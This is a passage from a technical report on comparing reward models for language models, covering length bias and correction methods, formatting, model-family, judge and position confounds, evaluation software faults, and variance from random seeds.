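| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The last two models' average scores differ by only 0.1 points, although BTRM-Qwen2-7B strongly favours elaborate answers and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct mildly favours plain ones. The first two models also have nearly equal averages, but one leads by 8 points on the easy comparisons and the other by 9.5 on the hard ones.

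These scores describe reward models from 2024. Hard accuracy also mixes length with formatting, because one of its three comparisons is between a detailed plain response and a detailed formatted one. Liu and colleagues checked whether the measure predicts anything about policies trained with four reward models. Policies trained with reward models that had higher hard accuracy in chat had benchmark scores that depended less on style, but four reward models are too few to establish this relationship.

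Length has been only a mild factor in some recent training runs. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two policies using scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (called Skywork-Llama-8B by Fein and colleagues). They averaged the results of three benchmarks, one for following instructions and two for open-ended answers.

| | Qwen3-4B: score | Qwen3-4B: tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: score | GLM-4.7-Flash: tokens |
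|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| After training | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| After training with a bonus for short answers | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

Ordinary training lengthened the responses by only 10 to 11%. The bonus for brevity, which went only to responses that the reward model already rated above average for their prompt, made responses about 32% shorter than ordinary training did, and the policies still kept 98 to 102% of the gain. So longer responses cannot explain much of the improvement. But the token counts include the policy's reasoning before it answers, so the answers alone may have changed in length by a different amount.

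### Matching

The simplest way to control for length is to compare only responses of about the same length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use matching to test whether length explains a single preference. They sort responses into five bins by token count and treat responses in the same bin as equally long. When a reward model prefers the longer of two responses, they create versions of each that keep its meaning but differ in length, use a classifier to check that the meaning is unchanged, and repeat the comparison with these versions. If the preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons, they attribute it to length.

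Hu and colleagues' method, AdapAlpaca, compares responses of similar length. GPT-4 answers every AlpacaEval instruction five times, in 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge then compares each tested answer with the GPT-4 answer from the same range. With GPT-4 as the judge and answers matched by length, win rates for three styles of answer came within about one point of those from human judges. Without matching, they were 3.5 to 5.2 points off.

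Matching assumes that one can change an answer's length without changing its content. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, expanding or shortening an answer may also change its quality. Wide length intervals cause another problem, because they count answers of 20 and 190 words as equally long.

A developer can also match lengths after generating the answers by keeping only prompts on which the two answers are nearly equal in length, as the reWordBench study did in one comparison. This shrinks the sample by removing the prompts on which the two reward models led to answers of very different lengths, so results on the remaining prompts may not reflect ordinary use.

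### Stratification

Stratification keeps all the data but fixes the weight of each group. The right-hand column of the invented example gives the average of two accuracies, one for pairs where the chosen response is longer and one for pairs where it is shorter. For head-to-head tests, the same method averages A's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer with its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter, which Dubois and colleagues call the length-balanced win rate.

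The method assumes that length no longer matters within a group. With only two groups that is doubtful, because a response that is ten words longer and one that is 500 words longer fall in the same group. Finer groups would help, but each would contain fewer pairs, and small groups make the result unstable. If the chosen response were shorter in only 30 of 1,000 pairs, each of those pairs would move the balanced accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and each of the others would move it by 0.05.

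Small groups also make the length-balanced win rate easier to game. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This raised the length-balanced win rate by 40.8 points over the uncorrected one. With their own regression method, the gain was 8.5 points.

### Regression

Regression estimates how much length affects the judge's verdicts and then predicts what the verdicts would have been at equal length. Applied to answers obtained with reward models A and B, the formula of Dubois and colleagues is

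P(A's answer wins on prompt x) = logistic[(θ_A − θ_B) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_A − ψ_B) · γ_x]

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

- θ_A − θ_B is the difference in overall strength.
- d is the length of A's answer minus that of B's, s is the standard deviation of this difference over all prompts, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so the first extra hundred words matter more than the fifth.
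- γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and ψ_A − ψ_B allows the two sides to respond to difficulty differently.

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each prompt from the results of all models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. They then fit the other terms to the judge's verdicts on the model under test. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

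Suppose θ_A − θ_B is 0.1, φ is 0.8, and A's answer is one standard deviation longer than B's. Ignoring prompt difficulty, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so A's predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.1 + 0.61), or 67%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.1), or 52.5%, so most of A's predicted lead comes from length.

On AlpacaEval, the correction made win rates depend less on whether a model was asked for concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the evidence for a real increase was modest (p = 0.07).

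Like AlpacaEval's length control, the "style control" in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, and in its second version, Arena-Hard-v2, adjusts win rates for length. Liu and colleagues explain that it also adjusts for markdown formatting, so style-controlled win rates are not comparable with AlpacaEval's length-controlled ones.

The regression assumes that length has the same effect on every prompt, although extra words probably help more in a tutorial than in a reply to a yes-or-no question. It also requires prompts on which the two answers are about equally long. If A's answers are always longer by a similar amount, we cannot tell from the data whether A wins because of its strength or its length. Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty on large values of φ, so in that case the regression would tend to attribute A's wins to strength and correct too little for length.

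Hu and colleagues criticise the method because its results were up to 24 points away from human judgments. The gap is partly a matter of asking different questions. People's ordinary verdicts include their own reaction to length, which the regression is meant to remove. A fairer test is to compare the length-controlled win rate with what people preferred when the answers were matched for length. Hu and colleagues report the numbers for this, here for the answers that three models wrote when asked to be concise:

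| Concise answers from | People, ordinary comparison | Length-controlled win rate | People, answers matched for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 9.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% |

For GPT-4 the gap shrinks from 24 points to 6. For the other two models it remains about 20, so the regression seems to overestimate the quality of their concise answers. This is probably because these answers were nearly always shorter than the baseline's, which averaged 364 words, so the regression had to extrapolate to equal length. For detailed answers from the same three models, its estimates were within four points of the matched human verdicts.

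### Calibrating the scores

The fourth method corrects the reward model's scores before anyone uses them. A crude version subtracts a fixed amount per character. Huang and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 per character, taken from earlier work, and found that it helped some reward models, harmed one and did nothing for another, because reward models score on different scales. Fein and colleagues report that on RewardBench 2, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses is about 20 for one Skywork model and 0.005 for DeBERTa. A response with 1,000 extra characters would lose one point, which is small compared with the first gap but far larger than the second.

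Huang and colleagues instead estimate the correction from the scores themselves:

1. Collect the lengths and scores of many responses.
2. For any given length, estimate the average score of responses of about that length. Their preferred version fits a local regression in which responses of the most similar length count most.
3. Subtract the gap that length alone would predict from the gap between the two scores.

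In section 1, reward model B scored the shorter lemming answer 0.2 and the longer one 2.2, a gap of 2.0. Suppose B's scores average 0.4 for answers as short as the first and 1.9 for answers as long as the second. Length alone then predicts a gap of 1.5, which leaves 0.5. The longer answer still scores higher after this adjustment, but the probability that it is better falls from 88% to 62%.

This method combined with the fixed penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The accuracy gain is less impressive than it looks, because marking down long answers should help most biased reward models on RewardBench, even if it would hurt them elsewhere.

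Calibration assumes that there are enough responses at every length, that the bias changes gradually with length, and that true quality is on average unrelated to length. The third assumption is the weakest. If longer answers often contain more useful information, as Hu and colleagues found, calibration removes some of the real difference in quality along with the bias.

Length calibration can also remove the correlation between length and score across prompts instead of the one within prompts. Some prompts call for long answers, and if a reward model also gives high scores on those prompts, length and score are correlated across the whole dataset. This correlation does not affect best-of-N selection, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues measured both correlations with 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Averaged over five reward models, the strength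 of the correlation was 0.316 across all prompts and only 0.10 within prompts. After calibration, the figures were 0.037 and 0.116. Three Skywork models that had mildly favoured long answers to the same prompt now favoured short ones.

This overcorrection can reduce accuracy. In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, calibration lowered the average share of correct selections from 62.1% to 61.2%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's share fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

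Fein and colleagues propose correcting the reward model internally instead. They average its internal activations for verbose answers and for concise ones, take the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove that component before the model computes a score. In the same selection test, this gave 62.8%, but nearly all the improvement came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

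Adjusting rewards for length during training risks discouraging responses that training would otherwise have encouraged. Even a small adjustment can do this when a policy's responses to one prompt have similar scores. In a test by Weng and colleagues, one such method caused 11.7% of responses to switch between being encouraged and discouraged when rewards were finely graded, and 0.3% when rewards were simply high or low.

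### When length is part of the effect

The main objection to length control is that it may remove part of the reward model's effect. Suppose that training with reward model A produces a policy that writes longer answers than training with reward model B does, and that users prefer the longer answers because they explain more. Length is then a mediator, meaning that A affects users' preference partly by making answers longer. Dubois and colleagues describe length this way. Their method estimates the direct effect, which is the preference that would remain if both policies wrote equally long answers. A developer who deploys A's policy gets the total effect, including any benefit or harm from the extra length.

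Hu and colleagues measured win-rate gains with and without length matching by comparing the language model TÜLU 2 before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For the 70B version, DPO lengthened the average answer from 184 to 267 words and raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points. The gain was 7.0 points against answers of matched length. For the 7B version, the gain was 4.7 points without matching and 3.2 with it. Length therefore does not explain most of the improvement, but neither figure is a corrected version of the other, because they measure different things.

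How well answers do at equal length also depends on what gets cut to shorten them. Weng and colleagues' training method kept nearly all of the gain, while two others that shortened responses by about the same amount kept only 68 to 76%. A regression gives a single figure for equal length, but there may be no actual set of shorter answers that achieves it.

The objection justifies using a raw win rate only if the judge's preference for length matches that of the eventual users. If the judge rewards padding that users would find tiresome, the raw result overstates A's benefit. Longer answers also take more time to read and more computation to generate, and a judge asked only to pick the better answer may ignore both.

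The objection does not apply to pairwise accuracy. The responses exist before either reward model scores them, so neither model can affect their length.

### Which result to report

It is best to report pairwise accuracy both overall and for each length group, along with the size of each group. Readers can then weight the groups to match their own use. In the invented example, someone who expects the longer answer to be better half the time would choose B, while someone who expects it to be better 80% of the time would choose A.

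For best-of-N selection and training, whether to use a raw or length-controlled win rate depends on the claim. A developer deciding which reward model to use needs the raw win rate, from a judge whose taste is similar to the users', and the average answer length on each side. A researcher who claims that model A is better at recognising good content needs a length-controlled result, because a raw win could come from length alone. If the answers are about equally long on most prompts, the raw result is enough for both purposes.

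When response lengths differ noticeably, developers should report both the raw and the length-controlled results. If A wins 58% of raw comparisons and 56% after length control, length hardly matters. If its win rate falls from 58% to 47%, A's advantage depends on its longer answers, and another statistical correction will not settle whether that is a good thing. To investigate, developers can ask users directly or retrain both policies with a common length target and compare their answers. They should also choose the method of length control before seeing the verdicts, since the four methods can produce different winners.

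## Formatting, model family, judge and software as confounds

Two responses of the same length can still differ in ways that have little to do with quality. One may use bold headings, come from a language model related to the reward model, or appear first when the judge compares them. The software that runs a reward model can also change its scores. Any of these can create or hide a lead.

### Formatting

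In all the mathematics items in RewardBench, the chosen response puts its final answer in a box, while the rejected one gives it under the header "# Answer". One item asks for angle B of a triangle inscribed in a circle, where side AB is a diameter and angle A is 14°. The correct response ends with a boxed 76° and the wrong one with "# Answer" and 90. A reward model that had only learned to score boxed answers higher would get every one of these items right without checking the mathematics.

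Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *reWordBench* by swapping the two formats without changing the answers or the reasoning. Nine of the ten reward models they tested lost 2 to 23 points of accuracy. The table shows four of them, with averages calculated for this report.

| Reward model | Original format | Swapped format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95% | 73% | 84% |
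| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 94% | 95% | 94.5% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98% | 91% | 94.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91% | 71% | 81% |

The first model's accuracy fell from just above 95% on the original items to 73% on the swapped ones. It leads InternLM2-20B-Reward by about one point on the original items and trails it by 22 points on the swapped ones. It cannot have relied on the format alone, since 73% is well above chance. The swapped items are no fairer than the originals, because they lower the score of a model that prefers boxes as much as the originals raise it, but averaging the two scores gives neither format an advantage.

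Testing the effect of most formatting requires purpose-made pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected responses that contained a pattern, such as bold text, and removed only that pattern, producing 200 pairs per pattern. A neutral judge or reward model would prefer the version with the pattern 50% of the time, counting ties as half.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji |
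|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases. The retraining weakened its preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists.

A reward model can learn to prefer bold text or lists from very little training data. Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs containing the formatting patterns from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and then repeated the training with a few added pairs in which the chosen response had bold text and the rejected one did not. The reward model preferred bold text 57.5% of the time without the added pairs, 66% when they made up 0.35% of the data, and 88% when they made up 0.70%. For lists, adding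 0.70% raised the preference from 51% to 77.5%. The base dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. Two reward models trained on almost the same data can therefore select answers with quite different formatting.

A preference for formatting can be justified, since a list can make instructions easier to follow. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore compares reward models and language-model judges with people on pairs that differ in one feature. The models preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time. They erred most clearly on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.

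Formatting can also make it hard to explain why one reward model trains a better policy. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on English data and another on multilingual data. On RM-Bench, the English model scored 83.3% and the multilingual model 83.8% when both responses were detailed and unformatted. Adding markdown to the wrong response lowered their scores to 75.8% and 79.8%. Yet the policy trained with the English model scored 87.0 on Arena-Hard, against 69.8 for the policy trained with the multilingual model. If the Arena-Hard judge also gives markdown higher scores, formatting may account for some of that gap. But the English model was also better at recognising correct answers on JudgeBench, which may be why it trained a better policy. Judging the same answers again with the markdown removed would help separate the two explanations.

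### Model family

A reward model may give higher scores to text that resembles the writing of the language model it was built from. Malik and colleagues tested this with 977 prompts and responses from eight language models, comparing ranks instead of raw scores.

The design accounts for differences in response quality by comparing how different reward models rank the same responses. If Tulu's responses are simply better, every reward model should rank them highly. A family preference exists if reward models built from Tulu rank them higher than reward models built from Llama or Qwen do. Malik and colleagues found a slight but statistically significant preference of this kind for all three families, and it persisted when they compared only reward models trained on the same data. Training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses written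 by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

Fein and colleagues put a number on a related effect, sensitivity to the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they calculated how typical the text was of language model m:

typicality for m = s_m − median of s for the other nine language models

Here s is the log-probability that a language model assigns to the response, divided by the response's length in bytes. Subtracting the median removes what makes a text probable for every model, such as common words. The correlations between typicality and the scores of five reward models had an average strength of about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variance in the reward ranks. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16% of the variance. Some of this correlation may reflect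 quality, because text typical of a strong language model may also be better.

Model family also affects a reward model's value biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that when reward models were trained on different base models with identical data and settings, the value differences that came from the base models persisted.

The largest measured effect of family appears in the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, where the policy was always Tulu 3 8B SFT (54.1 before training). Some of their reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and differed only in the language model they started from:

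| Training data | Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu 3 8B SFT (two models) | 60.0, 59.1 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Tulu | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (two models) | 72.9, 71.9 | 54.5, 55.8 |

Building the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised its benchmark score but lowered the trained policy's score by 3 to 6 points, more than half of the gain from training. The reward model and the policy started from different models, but both of those models descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues found the same gap when they weakened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

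Nobody knows exactly why this happens, though Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style may be part of the reason. All these runs used the same policy, so they don't show whether the Llama-based reward models would win with a Llama policy. To find out, a developer can train a policy from each family with each reward model, four combinations in all. If lineage is the cause, each reward model will do relatively better with the policy from its own family. If the same reward model wins by a similar margin with both policies, it is probably just better for training.

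### Labels and judges from one model family

For some prompts in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, GPT-4 decided which response counts as better. Wang and colleagues warn in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. These models also learn GPT-4's mistakes, which count as correct answers on these prompts.

They give no figure for the size of the advantage, but it could reverse a result, as in this invented example. Suppose a language model labels 200 pairs and gets 20 wrong. Reward model A was trained on labels from the same language model, and reward model B was trained on labels from people.

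| | Agrees with the 180 correct labels | Agrees with the 20 wrong labels | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 153 | 14 | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| B | 153 | 3 | 78.0% | 85.0% |

A appears to lead by 5.5 points, although B is better by 5.5. Errors unrelated to either model's training would not favour A in this way. To check for this, a developer can compare the reward models separately on items labelled by people and on items labelled by a language model, or have people relabel only the discordant pairs.

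A judge may also be lenient towards responses from its own model family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judge responses from various models. In a regression that accounted for each judge's strictness and each responding model's quality, judges were modestly less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable.

The simplest check is to repeat the judging with a model from another family. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) did this for 4,971 comparisons on 40 personality traits, such as tone. Replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash with Claude-Haiku-4.5 as the judge lowered the Gemini models' trait scores by 0.025 on average and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, both relative to GPT models. These shifts are small and concern traits rather than overall quality.

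A judge's bias toward a model family matters most when the responses come from several families. In a best-of-N test with a single policy, all candidates come from the same language model, so a general preference for that model's responses can't favor either reward model. The bias could still affect the result if one reward model tends to select answers that resemble the judge's own style.

### Order of presentation

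When comparing two answers, many language models favour the one in a particular position. Suppose A's and B's answers are equally good, but the judge picks whichever comes first on 30% of prompts and splits the rest evenly. If A's answer always comes first, A wins 65% of the time.

The standard check for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did this with 15 and later 16 language models and compared the results with random choice. A judge that chose at random would pick the first position in both orders on 25% of pairs and the second position in both on another 25%, so its verdict would flip on half of all pairs.

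*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to name a winner, the share of pairs on which the verdict flipped ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in responses, found that eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average.

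Other judges show little overall preference for either position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had 21 judges compare every pair in both orders and measured how far each judge's win rate for the first response was from 50%. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A low figure does not guarantee stable verdicts, because flips towards the first position and flips towards the second cancel out.

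The direction of position bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. In both orders, it chose whichever summary came second on 794 of these pairs and whichever came first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142 pairs, and its preference was much less one-sided.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), presentation order matters most when two responses are close in quality. This is a problem when comparing good reward models, which often select answers of similar quality.

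Judging each pair in both orders corrects the average for position bias. In the example above, A and B would each win 35% of prompts in both orders, and the verdict would flip on the other 30%, which would count as ties. Reporting these flips separately from pairs that the judge calls a tie both times is useful because two declared ties suggest that the answers are equally good, while a flip only shows that position decided the verdict.

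Judging each pair once, in random order, costs half as much and also removes the bias on average, but the position effect then adds noise. A third option, which *DIAL* (2026) discusses, is to include the order in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + δ · o)))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B, o is 1 when A's answer comes first and −1 when it comes second, and δ is the strength of the judge's preference for the first position. If A always comes first, o is always 1, so we cannot separate A's strength from the effect of position using the data.

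Removing the bias does not make a poor judge good. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied a related bias, in which a judge's rating depends on the order of the possible scores in the instructions. Rotating that order improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 cases, mostly for strongly biased judges. The other four cases were inconclusive.

Human judges can also have a position bias, but it need not be large. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference rated about 40,000 pairs on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better), and their average rating was −0.003. Position bias arises only when a judge or reward model compares responses directly, not when a reward model scores each response separately.

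### Software

The same reward model can get different accuracies on the same pairs. A user of RewardBench's software found that beaver-7b-v1.0-cost scored 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% on a test set with batch sizes of one, two and three, with nothing else changed. Batch size is the number of texts the program processes at a time, and it should not affect the result.

The researchers behind the software investigated, and described what they found in Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*. Several faults contributed:

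- Padding and truncation. Texts in a batch need equal lengths, so the program pads short ones and may cut long ones. Many reward models read the score at a marker that ends the text. For one model, the program cut that marker off.
- Faulty batching. The researchers put the same text into a batch five times. A DeBERTa model gave it scores from −1.98 to −2.74, whereas a correctly working model gave five identical scores.
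- Numerical precision. Models often run with 16-bit numbers to save memory, and small rounding differences can change which of two close scores is higher. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the problem without eliminating it.
- Chat templates. A chat template adds the markers that show where the user's message ends and the response begins. The original test had used the wrong template for this reward model.

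The researchers then repeated the test on 985 prompts with several batch sizes:

| Setup for beaver-7b-v1.0-cost | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong template, original padding and truncation | 43.1% | 47.7% |
| Wrong template, padding and truncation changed | 46.5% | 47.9% |
| Correct template, padding and truncation changed | 45.2% | 46.1% |

In the first row, raising the batch size from one to five changed the number of correct pairs by 45. The padding and truncation changes removed most of the variation, and using the correct template lowered the whole range by more than a point.

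This reward model was especially vulnerable because its average scores for chosen and rejected responses were almost equal, so small disturbances could reverse the order of many pairs. But even a stronger model, whose average scores differed by 2.6, ranged in accuracy from 76.4% to 77.6%. The researchers consider an error of 1 to 3% unavoidable on most results. Newer software may have fixed some of these faults, but a one-point difference in accuracy is still weak evidence when two groups used different setups.

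### Changing one factor at a time

A developer can test whether a confound explains A's lead over B by changing one factor, measuring the lead again, and restoring the original setting before changing the next. If removing markdown lowers both models' accuracies by ten points, the lead stays the same and the comparison is unaffected. In the test by Wu and colleagues, swapping the formats turned the Skywork model's lead of about 1 point over InternLM2-20B-Reward into a 22-point deficit.

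The software comes first, because errors there affect every later step:

1. Read a few inputs exactly as each reward model receives them, and check the template and the end of the text. Then score the same pairs with two batch sizes and with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. If the lead changes by a point, a lead of one point means nothing.
2. Fix the prompts, responses, labels and software settings, and record the lead. If a judge compares the responses, use both orders here and in every later step.
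3. Remove the formatting from both responses, or swap it between them, without changing the words.
4. Keep the responses and replace the source of the labels or verdicts, using people or a judge from another family.
5. Keep the prompts and replace the responses with ones from another model family. For pairwise accuracy, this also requires new labels, which should come from the same source as before.
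6. If the reward models are for training, repeat the comparison with a policy from another family, keeping the training prompts and settings the same.

Some factors overlap, so their effects cannot simply be added. Suppose A leads B by four points, and that removing the formatting or changing the judge would each shrink the lead by three points alone. If the first judge favoured A only because of its formatting, making both changes will still shrink the lead by three points, and A will stay ahead. If the two effects are separate, the lead will shrink by six points, and B will lead by two. Only a run with both changes can distinguish these cases.

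## How much of a difference comes from the random seed

A's lead over B can vanish when a developer retrains both reward models with new seeds, even if the formatting, judge and software stay the same. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the preference pairs, so a new seed gives a somewhat different reward model from the same data and settings.

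How much the random seed matters depends on the claim. A developer choosing between two finished reward models, A and B, doesn't need to retrain them with other seeds, because their scores won't change. A researcher who claims that A's training method is better than B's has only one example of what each method produces. Training one policy with A and another with B adds the randomness of policy training, even if the reward models stay fixed.

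### Where chance enters

| Source | What varies | Share of the variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base language model's initial weights and the text it learns from | σ²_pre / M | More base models (M) |
| Reward model training | The initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the pairs | 2σ²_rm / R | More reward models per method (R) |
| Policy training | The order of the prompts and the responses that the policy tries | 2σ²_pol / T | More trained policies per method (T) |
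| Test prompts | Which prompts are in the test | σ²_prompt / Q | More prompts (Q) |
| Sampling of responses | Which candidates or answers the policy writes | σ²_resp / (Q·K) | More prompts, or more answers per prompt (K) |
| Judge | The verdict on the same two answers | σ²_judge / (Q·K·J) | More prompts, answers or repeated verdicts (J) |

If the sources are independent, the variance of the measured difference D is the sum of these terms:

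Var(D) = σ²_pre/M + 2σ²_rm/R + 2σ²_pol/T + σ²_prompt/Q + σ²_resp/(Q·K) + σ²_judge/(Q·K·J)

The training terms have a factor of 2 because A and B each contribute their own noise. The pretraining term doesn't have this factor because both methods usually start from the same base model, so the base model's general quality cancels out. σ²_pre then measures how much A's advantage varies from one base model to another. For pairwise accuracy, the responses and labels are fixed, so the policy, sampling and judge terms drop out.

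Adding prompts reduces only the last three terms. As an invented example, suppose that each trained policy's score has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs, and that A's and B's policies get different results on 36% of prompts. With one run per method, training contributes 2 × 2² = 8 squared percentage points to the variance. With 500 prompts, the last three terms together contribute 0.36/500, or 7.2 squared percentage points. The standard error of the difference is therefore √15.2, or 3.9 percentage points.

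| Standard error of the difference | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 50,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run per method | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 runs per method | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

With one run per method, using a hundred times as many prompts lowers the standard error by only about a quarter. The table slightly understates the benefit of extra runs, because runs also differ in which prompts they do well on, and averaging over runs reduces that noise too.

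Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured how much of the variance in a computer-using agent's results came from the training data and how much from the seed. They trained the agent to correct specific mistakes, using three separately collected batches of data and eight seeds for each batch. On the hardest task, clicking a filter on a job site, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. About a third came from differences between runs that neither explained. Evaluating the same trained agent again gave the same result.

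This was not a reward model, so the percentages may not carry over, but two of the findings matter for planning repeated runs. Fixing the seed does not make a run repeatable, probably because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order. Retraining on the same preference pairs also leaves out the variation from collecting new ones. When Sahu and Pandey drew subsamples from one batch instead of using independent batches, the standard deviation they measured fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and almost no runs failed.

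### Similar accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the seed used in reward model training. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained each of these models five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models are small and old by current standards, but pretraining costs so much that the experiment would be hard to repeat with today's models.

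The table covers two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. The last two columns show how often two reward models selected the same response out of 16.

| Task and model size | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Same choice, different pretraining | Same choice, shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 44.7% | 69.5% |
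| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 39.4% | 65.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Replies, 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 40.6% | 62.0% |
| Replies, 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 43.6% | 54.7% |

The 25 reward models were nearly interchangeable on data like their training data, but two models with different pretraining seeds selected different responses more than half the time. They still agreed much more often than the 6% expected from random selection. Agreement did not increase with model size.

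Reward models with the same accuracy can choose differently, partly because accuracy depends on how many pairs a model gets wrong, not which ones. Suppose two reward models are both right on the same 600 of 1,000 pairs, and each is also right on 100 pairs that the other gets wrong. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but they disagree on 200 pairs.

Selecting the best of 16 responses is also a harder test of agreement than ordering two. The top response must outscore 15 others, and the best few may have almost the same score, so a small change in scores can put a different one on top. For the largest summarization reward models with different pretraining, agreement on the top response fell from 78% with two candidates to 40% with 16 and 26% with 64.

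The responses may also be unlike the training data. Preference labels constrain a reward model's scores only on responses similar to the labelled ones, and many scoring functions fit those labels about equally well. On other responses, the scores depend partly on what the base model happened to learn in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models' rankings of a policy's summaries diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak.

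Some of this disagreement was error rather than a choice between equally good responses. When the largest summary models selected from 64 candidates, the average selected response scored 2.88 on the reward model used to select it and 2.35 on reward models with different pretraining, while a random response scored 0.67. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one pretraining seed. Averaging the scores of five reward models with different pretraining seeds raised the win rate over unselected responses from 85.3% to 90.0%, as measured by a larger reward model. Averaging five that shared their pretraining raised it only to 87.3%.

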